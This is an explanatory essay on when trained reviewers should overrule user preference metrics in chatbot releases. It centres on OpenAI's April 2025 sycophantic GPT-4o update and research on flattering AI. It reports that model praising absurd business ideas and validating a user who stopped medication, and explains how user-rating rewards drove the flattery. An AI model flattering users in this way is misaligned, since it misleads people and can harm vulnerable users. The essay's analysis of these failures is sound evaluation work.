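# When trained reviewers should overrule user preference in AI model releases

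## What user metrics and trained reviewers each measure

Before AI companies update the model behind a chatbot, they try to find out whether the new version is better than the old one. They use two kinds of human evidence. The first is data from ordinary users, such as which of two answers they pick, how often they press thumbs up or thumbs down, and how much they use the product. The second is the judgement of trained reviewers, a much smaller group whom the company has selected and prepared to assess the model's behaviour against a stated standard, whether or not they personally like that behaviour.

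Deciding whether to release a model is hard when users and trained reviewers disagree about it. Suppose a small share of users have tried a candidate model (a version the company is considering releasing) and prefer it to the current one, but several trained reviewers who have also spent time with it object. The reviewers may think it flatters people, or they may only be able to report that something feels wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

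Users and trained reviewers mostly answer different questions when they judge a model's quality, so a larger sample is not enough reason to trust one group's judgment over the other's.

### The stages before a release

OpenAI has described four main kinds of check on a candidate, and they produce very different sorts of output.

In automated offline evaluations, the company scores the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts that cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It treats those scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be to people.

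Expert testing produces impressions from staff who spend a good deal of time talking to the model, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who are very familiar with the Model Spec, the company's written standard for how its models should behave. Their role is to catch what the automated scores and user numbers might miss.

Safety evaluations are closer to pass-or-fail tests, and a fail can block a release. As of May 2025, they mostly covered the harm a malicious user could do with the model's help and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating invented facts), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. For its most capable models, it adds red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and tests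 for severe dangers such as help with bioweapons.

After the safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users. The test gives the new version to randomly chosen users and the old one to others, then compares what they do. It produces the user preference metrics, which are aggregate signs of what people like: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns, and the win rate (the share of side-by-side comparisons in which users choose the new version).

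Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that all this adds up to something like hundreds of signals before a release. Nearly all of them are numbers, but the reviewers' contribution is mostly qualitative, and the same newsletter acknowledged that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". Unlike a win rate, a reviewer's impression that a model "felt off" has no sample size or margin of error.

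OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a later addition to the routine, which falls between the automated tests and the A/B test. The company takes recent real conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. Automated graders then count how often a given kind of bad behaviour appears. This gives the company a rate per 100,000 messages without exposing users to the candidate.

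Expert judgement is still needed, and in one area its share seems to be growing. In its 2026 system card (a public report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists the evidence behind its assessment of catastrophic risk: automated evaluations, attacks on the model by outside experts, and trials of how far the model helps people with dangerous tasks. Subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and one named officer makes the determination. But the model scored near the maximum on many of the most concrete tests, so the company had to rely on trends and on reports from its own staff. It described those reports as subjective and not necessarily reliable. Catastrophic risk is a different subject from a chatbot's tone, but the difficulty is similar, because tests with clear scores leave some of the questions unanswered.

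### Two kinds of test in sensory science

Food companies have long dealt with a version of this problem. Sensory science, the study of how people perceive food and other products, developed around decisions about what to sell. In *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, Lawless (2013) reduces those decisions to whether the new product is perceptibly different from the old one, what its characteristics are, and whether consumers will like it.

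Analytic tests examine whether products differ and what characteristics they have. In the triangle test, a taster gets three coded samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, so if a group does clearly better than that, some of its members can taste a difference. To find out what the difference is, a company uses a trained panel, a small group screened and then taught to detect and rate particular properties. Lawless prints a sample score sheet for peanut butter that has lines for visible oil, oxidized aroma, stickiness and how quickly the peanut butter melts in the mouth, but none for whether the taster likes it.

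Hedonic tests measure how much people like a product. The testers are ordinary consumers who regularly buy that type of product, typically 100 or more for each product tested. They either score a product on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely" or try two products and choose one. ASTM, a standards organisation, warns that the two methods don't always give similar results.

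That warning matters for chatbots because "users liked it" can refer to several different measurements. A thumbs up is a crude liking score for a single answer, while a win rate comes from choices between two answers. Usage is not, strictly, a hedonic test. According to the German standards body DIN, the international standard for such tests covers people's answers to questions but not their behaviour, such as how much they eat when they can take what they want. Usage can differ from liking because people go back for more of things they wouldn't rate highly.

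Sensory scientists choose a test method to suit the question and participants to suit the method, a rule Lawless calls the central dogma of the field. They don't ask a trained panel what it likes, and they are very careful about asking consumers for a technical diagnosis. *Procedures for the Sensory Evaluation of Horticultural Crops* (Heintz and Kader, 1983) describes asking a laboratory panel for its preference as the most common mistake in sensory testing. Guidelines from the Society of Sensory Professionals (2018) still forbid it.

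This strictness is partly due to how training changes the way people judge a product. Ares and Varela point out in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* that trained assessors learn to set aside their own preferences and judge by specific criteria. Lawless explains that when a panel builds its vocabulary, it throws out every word that expresses liking or disliking, and avoids words like "creaminess" that combine several sensations. Shoppers instead react to the product as a whole, with what Lawless calls the "yum or yuck" response. Someone who has practised breaking that reaction into parts is no longer a good guide to how other people will react.

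Descriptive panels are also too small to measure a market's preference, since they usually have 8 to 12 members. If 60% of a market would prefer a new product, there is still about a 37% chance that five or fewer of ten people drawn at random from that market would prefer it, so the panel would fail to show the majority. Real panels are worse than random draws for this purpose because, as Heintz and Kader note, their members tend to be people who work near the laboratory. Similarly, a chatbot company's reviewers are often people who design chatbots.

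The rule against asking consumers for diagnosis exists because they may misunderstand the terms. Panel leaders often have to teach a word like "astringency" with examples, and an untrained person who rates it may be rating something else. This half of the rule is less strict than the other. The Society of Sensory Professionals lets either group rate the strength of an attribute, depending on the detail needed, and Ares and Varela dispute how much training such work takes. Chatbot feedback has a similar problem. A thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI says, but the rating alone doesn't show what.

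A trained panel can also be too sensitive. Lawless cautions that practised tasters may find statistically reliable differences that no consumer would care about. So even when reviewers are right that a model has changed, the change may not be important.

OpenAI's expert testing seems to mix the two kinds of judgment. The company wants its testers to consider whether the model's responses feel helpful and respectful and whether they fit the values in the Model Spec, and it openly says that taste plays a part. Trained people can reasonably judge whether an answer fits a written standard, but whether it feels helpful is close to a hedonic question, and model designers are among the people least likely to answer that as other users would. An objection from such a session could be of either kind, and the reviewer may not have worked out which.

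### Three claims inside one objection

When a reviewer objects to a candidate that users prefer, the objection may contain any of these claims:

1. Users will dislike this.
2. The model has property X.
3. Property X breaks our standard, or it harms people.

Weighing reviewers against metrics depends on distinguishing these claims, because each needs different evidence and a reviewer who is reliable on one may be useless on another.

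In an invented example, a reviewer writes, "Users won't like this version. It gushes over weak business plans, and that isn't honest." Meanwhile, users preferred the new version in 56% of 10,000 side-by-side comparisons, each made by a different user.

The reviewer's prediction about what users would like was wrong, at least for the people in the test. If users were indifferent, chance alone would typically move the win rate about half a percentage point away from 50% (0.5 divided by the square root of 10,000). The actual gap is twelve times that, well above the usual threshold for a preference test, which Lawless gives as 1.96 times. Tastes may change over a longer period, and, as Lawless also notes, an average can hide a group of people who strongly dislike the model. Still, 10,000 users are better evidence of what users like now than one reviewer, or even a dozen, so the reviewer should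 concede the point.

The win rate is weak evidence about the gushing in either direction. Users might have preferred the new version because it praised them, despite the praise, or because it was quicker and clearer and the praise never came up. If one comparison in a hundred involved a business plan, the new version could have won all of those instead of losing all of them, and the overall win rate would have moved by only one percentage point. The company could learn far more from an analytic test. It could give both versions the same weak plans and have reviewers rate the praise in each answer without knowing which version wrote it. Food panels work in the same way, using random three-digit codes to label samples and not allowing panelists to confer.

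Replaying old conversations would also help by showing how often the gushing happens in ordinary use. In OpenAI's studies of its GPT-5 models, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or roughly 7, with much larger errors at the extremes. The company doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. That is enough for a model that gushes regularly but not for a rare and terrible answer, which a reviewer who goes looking for problems may be better at finding.

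No win rate, including the 56%, can settle the remaining charge of dishonesty, which depends on what the standard requires. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists honesty and the avoidance of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) among the model's default behaviours. Some defaults give way when a user asks for something else. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, but truthfulness yields only to an explicit instruction. Gushing at a user who asked for a pep talk therefore differs from gushing at one who asked whether a plan would work. Someone has to read the conversation alongside the rule to tell these cases apart.

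This reasoning depends heavily on there being a written rule. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Without one, a reviewer's objection is closer to personal taste, which users have a stronger claim to judge. Users can also reasonably want the rule itself to change, and OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec. That is a reason to amend the document, but picking the more pleasant of two answers doesn't show whether users want the model to be honest with them.

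Harm is a separate matter because it's a factual claim about what happens after the chat. A user might give a thumbs up to praise for a business idea and put their savings into the business a month later, but the data would include only the thumbs up. OpenAI concluded that its own A/B tests of the GPT-4o update lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, and detecting sycophancy is easier than tracing its consequences. Reviewers aren't in a strong position to judge harm either. Knowing a standard thoroughly makes them good at spotting breaches of it, but not obviously good at predicting who will go bankrupt.

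Sensory science has less to offer here. In Lawless's account, the panel reports only how bitter the peanut butter is, and a consumer test then shows whether the bitterness matters. That approach makes sense when a product exists mainly for people to enjoy. But people also go to chatbots for advice, and they can enjoy bad advice very much. An AI company that likewise let consumer tests decide what matters could not act on a charge of dishonesty against a model its users liked.

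## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies rarely publish their internal arguments about a release. OpenAI did so on 2 May 2025, a week after releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, and much of what outsiders know about the decision to release it comes from that account. Reporters later interviewed OpenAI employees whose recollections don't fully match the account on how specific the reviewers' warning was.

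### How the update became sycophantic

In the year after adding GPT-4o to ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. To produce such an update, staff often make many small changes to the training process, test them separately and combine them into one candidate. For the April candidate, they combined changes they hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations with a user) and more recent data.

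The feedback change affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

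Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can still do harm together. Suppose the original reward signals score a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer two points higher. If user ratings get 30% of the total weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Now suppose memory makes the flattery more personal, and users rate it three points higher. The flattering answer then wins by 0.9 to 0.7, and training pushes the model towards it. In this example, neither the ratings nor the memory feature does damage without the other, so testing them separately would reveal nothing wrong.

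OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its employees gave other partial explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the incident by four former US government technologists, quotes two employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions from the company to the model) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. These explanations could all be true, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each one mattered.

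### The decision to launch

The April candidate's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's two statements about the incident do not include the win rate or the number of users in the test.

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which also count in its A/B tests. Training on these ratings will probably improve a model's ratings whether or not its answers have become more useful.

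None of the release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't yet made that work part of its release process. The Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't measure whether the model's responses complied with it, so the people doing hands-on testing were the most likely to notice a violation.

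According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing it as a risk for GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well.

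The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon began sharing alarming answers, and Georgetown Law lists several. In one, ChatGPT praised a business that would sell literal "shit on a stick". In another, it said it was proud of a user for speaking their truth after they reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

OpenAI watched the feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had accepted that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it started moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers. Three days later, it disclosed their doubts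 in the longer account and called the launch "the wrong call".

### Two accounts of the warning

Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

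HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The reporters describe the fault more precisely, writing that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss "this problem of sycophancy".

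That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The reporters mention the channel before they describe the launch decision, but they don't date it or say whether the decision-makers had read it. The channel could have been part of the general discussions of sycophancy that OpenAI acknowledges, or the team could have made a specific objection to HH that OpenAI left out of its account. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

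Retellings have made the warning sound stronger. The Decoder, a technology news site, said the investigation showed that Model Behavior "warned against the release" and found HH too "sycophantic". In the original article, the reporters attribute only the words "felt off" to the team when describing its verdict on HH, and nobody says the team recommended against a launch.

The exact wording matters because the two versions would have given OpenAI very different evidence. A few testers' vague unease is easy to overrule, perhaps reasonably. If the team responsible for tone had said that HH was sycophantic, it would have been reporting a violation of a written rule, which the company could have checked with a blind comparison. It would have been a much worse mistake to override that warning without checking it.

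Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the release and what internal documents show the company knew about the risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries partly answer the first question by naming Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as overseeing the update, but they don't say who made the final decision or what that person had heard from the testers.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important commitment was to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do this on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In the account of 2 May it also undertook to:

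- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, weighing numbers and qualitative evidence together
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users who volunteer try a model before launch and comment on it
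- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

OpenAI said it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". In its first statement, the company also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback and to let users choose among several default personalities.

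Under OpenAI's commitment to block launches, a qualitative objection is enough to stop a release, but the company didn't say how many testers would have to object, how specific their objections would have to be, or who would decide. If "some" testers again reported that a popular candidate model felt slightly off, a manager could either hold the release and cite the commitment, or launch the model and say the company had weighed the evidence.

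Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether OpenAI was keeping its word, because a company can block a launch without telling anyone. Three months after the incident, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy was easier to check. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, gave sycophancy scores for a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad answer. Lower scores were better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, against 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded it, and 0.040 for the slower gpt-5-thinking. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and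 75% less common among paying users.

The A/B figures are more interesting because they fill the gap OpenAI identified in April. The company was now using the test to look at how the model affected users as well as whether they liked it.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If it used a similar grader for the tests, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader detects, while keeping subtler kinds. OpenAI didn't explain the scale of the offline score, so 0.145 doesn't necessarily mean that 14.5% of answers were sycophantic. It also compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o then in use, not with HH, so nobody outside the company can tell how HH would have scored or whether the new test would have stopped its release.

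OpenAI later published tests for two related dangers. Emotional reliance means unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The category OpenAI labels mental health covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 with an update released on 3 October, which the company had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. For its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced fixed conversations with simulated users who respond to the model over a long exchange. In the table, a score of 1 means that no graded answer broke OpenAI's policies.

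| Model | Type of test | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Fixed conversations | 0.273 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Fixed conversations | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Simulated users | 0.832 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Simulated users | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Simulated users | 0.985 | 0.992 |

The scores for fixed conversations and simulated users aren't comparable. The August scores are also worse than they would have been in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Still, they show that one good score guarantees little. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month with a large measured drop in sycophancy, but that month's default model failed almost three-quarters of a set of hard mental health cases that the company wrote later.

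OpenAI's published sycophancy scores are hard to find after August 2025. The October addendum and the cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant have none. Neither do the safety sections of *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI may well have continued to measure sycophancy privately. The scores it does publish are also hard to interpret. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the GPT-5.1 card gives "vanishingly little detail" about what its main benchmark tests, beyond the category names.

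These cards also show that a worse score doesn't automatically stop a release. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed tests of both mental health and emotional reliance. Early A/B tests suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but with low confidence, because bad answers are so rare and the tests so small that the margins of error are wide. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating. The release didn't break OpenAI's promise of May 2025, since the company never said that every decline would block a launch, but it shows how much discretion the company kept.

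By September 2026 OpenAI was using blocking tests elsewhere too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that could stop even OpenAI's own staff from using a model widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's ability to hack and to act on its own, so they are weak evidence of how the company would handle a chatbot that merely felt wrong.

The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

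### How far the lesson reaches

The obvious lesson is that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. On the day the company published its longer account, Willison wrote that the biggest mistake seemed to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, and now says the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important".

The public knows that some testers found the model slightly off only because the launch went wrong and OpenAI published a post-mortem. The company hasn't said what testers thought of the other four major updates. Their complaint in April deserved a great deal of attention if they had never complained before, but it gave OpenAI almost no information if they complained about every update. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require records of the launches that went well.

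It's also unclear how much the testers had understood. Some were worried about tone and style, and flattery is partly a matter of tone, so they may have been reacting to the sycophancy without naming it. But a tester who missed the old model's voice could have used the same words. OpenAI interpreted the testers' concerns as evidence of a blind spot in its metrics after it already knew what the blind spot was.

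Despite the backlash, the A/B test may have correctly measured what most users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but a vocal minority can object to a model that most users enjoy. There is also little evidence that HH itself caused lasting harm. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases are a strong reason to worry about chatbots that validate everything, but HH was in general use for only a few days, and Altman was already receiving strange emails from enthralled users in March, before the update.

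According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. It had begun work on them, but Anthropic had already built one in 2022. With such a test, OpenAI might never have had to choose between its users' preferences and its testers' concerns, because the test would have measured what made the testers uneasy. This is a good argument for building tests for known problems. Tests help less with problems that nobody has thought to test for, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations will always miss some.

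OpenAI's decision to replace HH with GG, an update from late March, further complicates the case for the testers. The company went back to GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too, and Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoyingly flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report what Model Behavior thought of GG. If the team approved it without complaint, the reviewers who sensed trouble in HH had missed a version of the same fault a month earlier.

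## How to read a positive preference result

A positive preference result, like the one OpenAI had for HH, supports only the conclusion that people like those in the test, doing the things they did in the test, tended to choose the new version. That version could still cause harm that is rare or falls on a minority, have effects that take weeks to appear, or have defects that people enjoy.

### What a win rate establishes

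Suppose 4,000 users each compare one answer from a candidate model with one from the current model, and 55% choose the candidate. The standard error, which measures how much such a result typically varies by chance, is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 53.5% to 56.5%. The whole interval is above 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain the candidate's lead.

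That calculation treats the 4,000 comparisons as independent. If 400 users made ten comparisons each, each user's tastes would be counted ten times. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's choices. If ρ is 0.2, the 4,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 1,430 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 52.4% to 57.6%. The candidate still wins, but a 52% result would no longer be convincing, as it would have been with 4,000 independent comparisons.

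Ties matter too, because companies often leave them out of a win rate. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters declared a tie, or called both answers bad, 27.5% of the time. If ties were equally common in the invented test and the company dropped them, a 55% win rate would mean the candidate won about 40% of all comparisons and the old model won 33%.

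Many of the remaining votes may mean little. The LMArena data included over 1,000 prompts that were just greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them. Some voters may have had a real preference for one reply, but many probably chose almost at random.

A company could find out whether a win rate reflects firm preferences or mostly random choices by giving people the same comparison twice, with the answers in a different order. Suppose 55% of users always prefer the new model and 45% always prefer the old one. Nobody would change their choice the second time, and the release would disappoint almost half of all users. Now suppose 10% firmly prefer the new model and the other 90% choose at random. The win rate would still be 55%, but about 45% of users would reverse their choice, and hardly anyone would mind the release.

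There is little evidence on how consistent consumers are. Sipos, Ágoston and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to measure consumer's inconsistency in sensory testing?* that sensory scientists have many ways to check trained assessors but no developed statistical indicators for consumers. They had 100 people rate biscuits on two scales, one for how much they liked a property such as hardness, and one for whether there was too little of it, too much, or the right amount. Of the "extremely dislike" ratings, 11% were paired with "just about right". One participant's two sets of answers were essentially unrelated. The experiment measured contradictions between scales, not reversals of a repeated choice, so it can't be used to estimate a reversal rate for chatbots, but it does suggest that a company should measure its own rate.

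Random votes pull a win rate towards 50%, so they usually make a real preference look smaller than it is. They don't make a bad model win. More serious problems arise when the votes are sincere.

### Harm that is too rare or too concentrated

If the candidate gives a dangerous answer once in every 2,000 conversations, the chance that none appears in 4,000 conversations is (1 − 1/2,000) to the power of 4,000, or about 14%. On average, two would appear. Even if both users voted against them, the win rate would change by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice from the votes.

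The company could instead have people check every conversation. If they found no dangerous answers in 4,000, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would still be about 3/4,000, or one in 1,333. This comes from solving (1 − p)^4,000 = 0.05 for p, which is approximately three divided by the number of cases (the rule of three). At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would give about 750 dangerous answers daily. The bound also assumes that the checkers miss nothing. If they catch only half of the dangerous answers, it doubles to about one in 667.

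Larger samples help, but they have to get large quickly. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations.

A harm can also be common among a small group. Suppose 90% of users are in one group, and 56% of them prefer the candidate, but only 46% of the remaining 10% do. The overall win rate is 0.9 × 56% + 0.1 × 46% = 55%. The smaller group could be people who write in a particular language or use the chatbot for emotional support.

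Breaking down the results by group would only partly answer the question in a test of this size. Only 400 of the 4,000 users would be in the smaller group, so the confidence interval around their 46% would run from about 41% to 51%. The company could be confident that the group liked the candidate less than everyone else did, but not that most of the group preferred the old model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that majority, it would need about 1,200 users from the group.

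On LMArena, such differences appear between topics. Jung and colleagues found that programming and software development made up about 30% of the prompts, far more than a typical person would send. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics. An overall win rate is a weighted average, and the weights depend on who took part and what they asked.

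### When people like the defect

Voters sometimes miss a defect. Jung and colleagues used two AI graders to mark LMArena answers to mathematics questions, and kept the 2,143 questions on which the graders agreed. In 23% of those, one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters picked the right one 74% of the time. That's much better than chance, but voters still penalized wrong answers less than they should have, particularly on fiddly calculations such as taxes and discounts.

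Flattery is a harder case because the defect can be the reason users prefer a response. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either sided with that person or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other party. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

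Participants preferred the flattering replies, rating them about 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the source of those replies roughly 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They were also more certain that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the two imagined disputes and by 25% in the live conversations. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In the messages participants wrote, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

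The model that made people less willing to make amends scored higher on quality ratings, trust and intention to use it again. A company that looked only at those three measures would have released it.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. Participants met either an AI that backed them or one that disapproved of them, so some of the gap probably comes from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings of willingness to apologise measure intentions, not what people went on to do. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

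In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral AI that gave several perspectives without taking a side. In one of their studies, 500 people each had short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled models: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which model they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

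This is very close to the preference test a company would run, and people preferred the sycophantic AI by a wide margin. But the evidence of harm was weaker when the sycophantic AI was compared with a neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the same researchers found that one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result is a reason to suspect that the disapproving AI produced part of the effect they found.

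Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic, or strongly sycophantic. In the experiment, 200 people each discussed political questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others each used one for feedback on emails they had written. When simulated users repeatedly pushed back on its answers, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. Yet the participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others.

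The two sycophantic versions got no higher ratings than the default. With only about 50 people per version, each study could easily have missed a modest difference. But the default was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one benchmark, and extra flattery plausibly adds little once a model is agreeable enough. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions either.

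Together, the experiments give stronger evidence that people mark a model down for disagreeing with them than that they reward every additional compliment. This affects how to read losses as well as wins. If a company makes its chatbot more candid, the new version may lose to a more flattering predecessor, and that loss would be weak evidence of which one gives better advice.

### Effects that take weeks

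Most preference tests capture a first impression. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how long such impressions last. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm, joking and eager for friendship. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

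After the first conversation, participants rated the friendship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because participants found the friendship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than at first and the cold ones more engaging. They never rated the friendship-seeking versions as more helpful. Participants also grew more attached over time. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness rose faster among those with a friendship-seeking model. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to anyone's psychological or social health.

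Kirk and colleagues used models they had deliberately made cold as the comparison, so the early lead over an ordinary chatbot would be smaller. Even so, a company that ran a one-day test would have measured the 11 points and missed both the decline and the attachment.

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. By the end, users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They were also closer to treating the AI as an equal alternative to friends and family when they wanted advice, though they didn't spend less time with other people. A thumbs-up button would not have detected the difference in satisfaction. However, the difference is small and the measure was exploratory,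 so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

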